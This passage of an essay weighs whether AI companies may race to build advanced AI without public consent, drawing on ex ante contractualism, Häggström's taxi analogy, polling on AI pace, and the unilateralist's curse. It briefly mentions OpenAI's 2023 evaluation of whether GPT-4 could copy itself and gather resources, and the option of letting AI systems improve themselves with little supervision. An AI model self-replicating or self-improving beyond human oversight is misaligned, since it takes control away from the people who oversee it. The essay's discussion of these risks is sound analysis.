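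In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main example before criticising his view. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If we choose the second vaccine, somebody will almost certainly die, and dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick still prefers the second vaccine because he looks at each child's prospects beforehand. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Whatever happens, we can tell every child that we chose the vaccine that gave them better prospects.

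Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but thinks it fails. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one in the thin box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose thick glass will deflect the bullets but leave them with scars that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the thin box, on Frick's view you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so on the same view you should let one of them die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

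This objection does little to help either critics or defenders of AI companies. A catastrophe would leave no survivors who had each gained a small benefit through one person's death. Frick's test is therefore more promising here than in the hostage case. If the company's work lowers everyone's risk from 40% to 35% and harms nobody in any other way, then staying is better for each person than leaving.

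Frick's principle requires that staying and racing be better than every *other* option, and that doesn't follow. A slower pace for the whole industry might be better still. But people would disagree about that, because some stand to gain more from AI than others.

Suppose hurrying carries a 35% risk of catastrophe but otherwise soon produces a cure for a disease that is killing a 70-year-old. Going slowly carries a 10% risk, but the cure arrives too late. If the cure would give the patient 15 more years, then by going slowly the patient loses a 65% chance of those years, or almost ten years on average. If we hurry, a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left faces an extra 25% chance of losing them all, or 15 years on average. The 20-year-old has the stronger complaint, so on Frick's view we should go slowly. If AI could give the patient 30 years, the patient's complaint would be stronger, and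 we should hurry.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker would accept a substantial risk of extinction on everyone's behalf rather than stop AI altogether. He argues that all of us are going to die and that AGI is the only plausible way to prevent it, so extinction would only change the timing of deaths that were already going to happen. Some people would accept that bet for themselves, but a parent might reasonably refuse it on behalf of a child, and others care whether humanity continues after their own deaths. Decker also compares building AGI with never building it, while most proposals for slowing down would only delay its benefits.

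Sick people haven't agreed to a slowdown either, but on Foot's account their claim is weaker. A company that works more slowly on a cure fails to save people, while one that builds a fatal system kills them.

### Asking the passengers

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi ride in which the reader is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model at the time. The potential benefits were far greater than saving five minutes, but Altman was also risking eight billion lives, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the odds. Unlike the driver, he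 did not ask the people he was putting at risk.

A defender of the companies can say that the story leaves out the rivals. The driver could wait for the bridge, whereas a careful company believes that a rival is about to make the jump with the same passengers on board. Häggström lists this belief among his explanations for the race and warns that an explanation isn't an excuse. He is right, but taking the wheel might still be justified if the careful driver would make the jump safer. Even then, the passengers should have a say, because they might prefer to stop both drivers.

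Häggström concedes that the acceptable level of risk can't be zero, because even crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. But a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people still means 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and decision theorists disagree about whether such calculations are a sound guide.

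The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept in return for continuing AI development their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns that if developers accepted that risk with each new model, extinction would become more likely than not after a few dozen releases. He doesn't say what risk he would accept, but he thinks the present risk is far above it and that developers should have to prove otherwise before they release anything.

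There is a precedent for taking such a risk without asking. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project concluded that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström notes that a report on the question still called further work "highly desirable", but the test went ahead. He also notes that OpenAI used similar language in 2023 about whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and OpenAI too went ahead with the release.

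Häggström nevertheless doubts that informed consent, as doctors use the term, can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, nobody could build anything large, but without vetoes some people will bear risks they refused. He concludes that the companies need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was close to being met.

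**Public opinion.** In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An October poll found 64%, 27% and 8% for the same three answers. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

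Survey results vary more on what to do about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of respondents to its 2025 survey wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. In September 2026, 68% of voters backed a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). But that month CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative when they had to choose between policies.

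Some of these differences must come from the wording, since "until proven safe" makes a pause sound temporary and sensible, while "ban" and "stop" sound permanent. In all of the polls, though, most Americans don't want AI companies to go as fast as they can. That doesn't show whether they would want a careful company to leave the race while others continued, because someone could answer "too fast" and still hope that Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals. Americans are also only about 4% of the people AI development could put at risk.

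A company has only slight grounds for claiming permission from elected governments that could stop it and haven't. Few candidates discussed the risk, so voters can't be said to have approved of it, and no government can agree to it on behalf of other countries. In October, 67% of Americans disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, so his refusal to slow down is weak evidence of what they would accept.

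Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that the public funds and fuels this technology and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth. Coxon made a similar complaint from inside the industry, calling entry into the "endgame" a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Unlike Jim, who had the captives' permission, a company doesn't have the public's, so these complaints would apply even if it had calculated the risk perfectly.

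### Five well-meaning actors

There is also a statistical reason not to leave the decision to each company. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for the world, but each may misjudge whether the act would be good. The act goes ahead if even one member thinks it should, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

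Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of five well-meaning actors, none of them reckless or biased, has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that somebody acts. With ten actors, that chance rises to 65%.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them, but one person's decision was enough. Another example is Joseph Rotblat, who resolved in 1939 to tell nobody that an atomic bomb might be possible. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project.

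The founding of the AI companies looks similar, since in Häggström's account several of them were started partly out of distrust of an earlier one. Other people who worried about AI could have started a company but decided not to. The founders were presumably among those most confident that they would do more good than harm, as the curse would lead us to expect, whether or not they were right.

However, the model assumes that the act has the same value whoever does it, whereas the argument for continuing is that a careful company's system would be safer. The model also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes. If all five actors always erred together, the chance that any of them acted would be only 10%. Once several companies are racing, one company's decision to continue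 also no longer determines whether a race happens. The curse is therefore better at explaining how the race began than at showing that one company should leave it.

It applies more directly to decisions that a leading company makes first, such as whether to let AI systems improve themselves with little human supervision. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by sharing their evidence and discussing it. If that isn't possible, they can imagine that everyone else has considered the question and decided not to act, and ask whether they would still trust their own estimate. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act whenever the estimated value of acting is above zero, but each of four actors should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

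Voting works better still. If the five actors go ahead only when at least three approve, the chance of taking the harmful step falls from 41% to about 0.9%. The vote is just as reliable when the act is good and each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Giving every actor a veto would create the opposite problem, a 41% chance that somebody blocks a good act. The same arithmetic supports Häggström's preference for collective consent, because if eight billion people each had a veto, even an excellent project would never begin.
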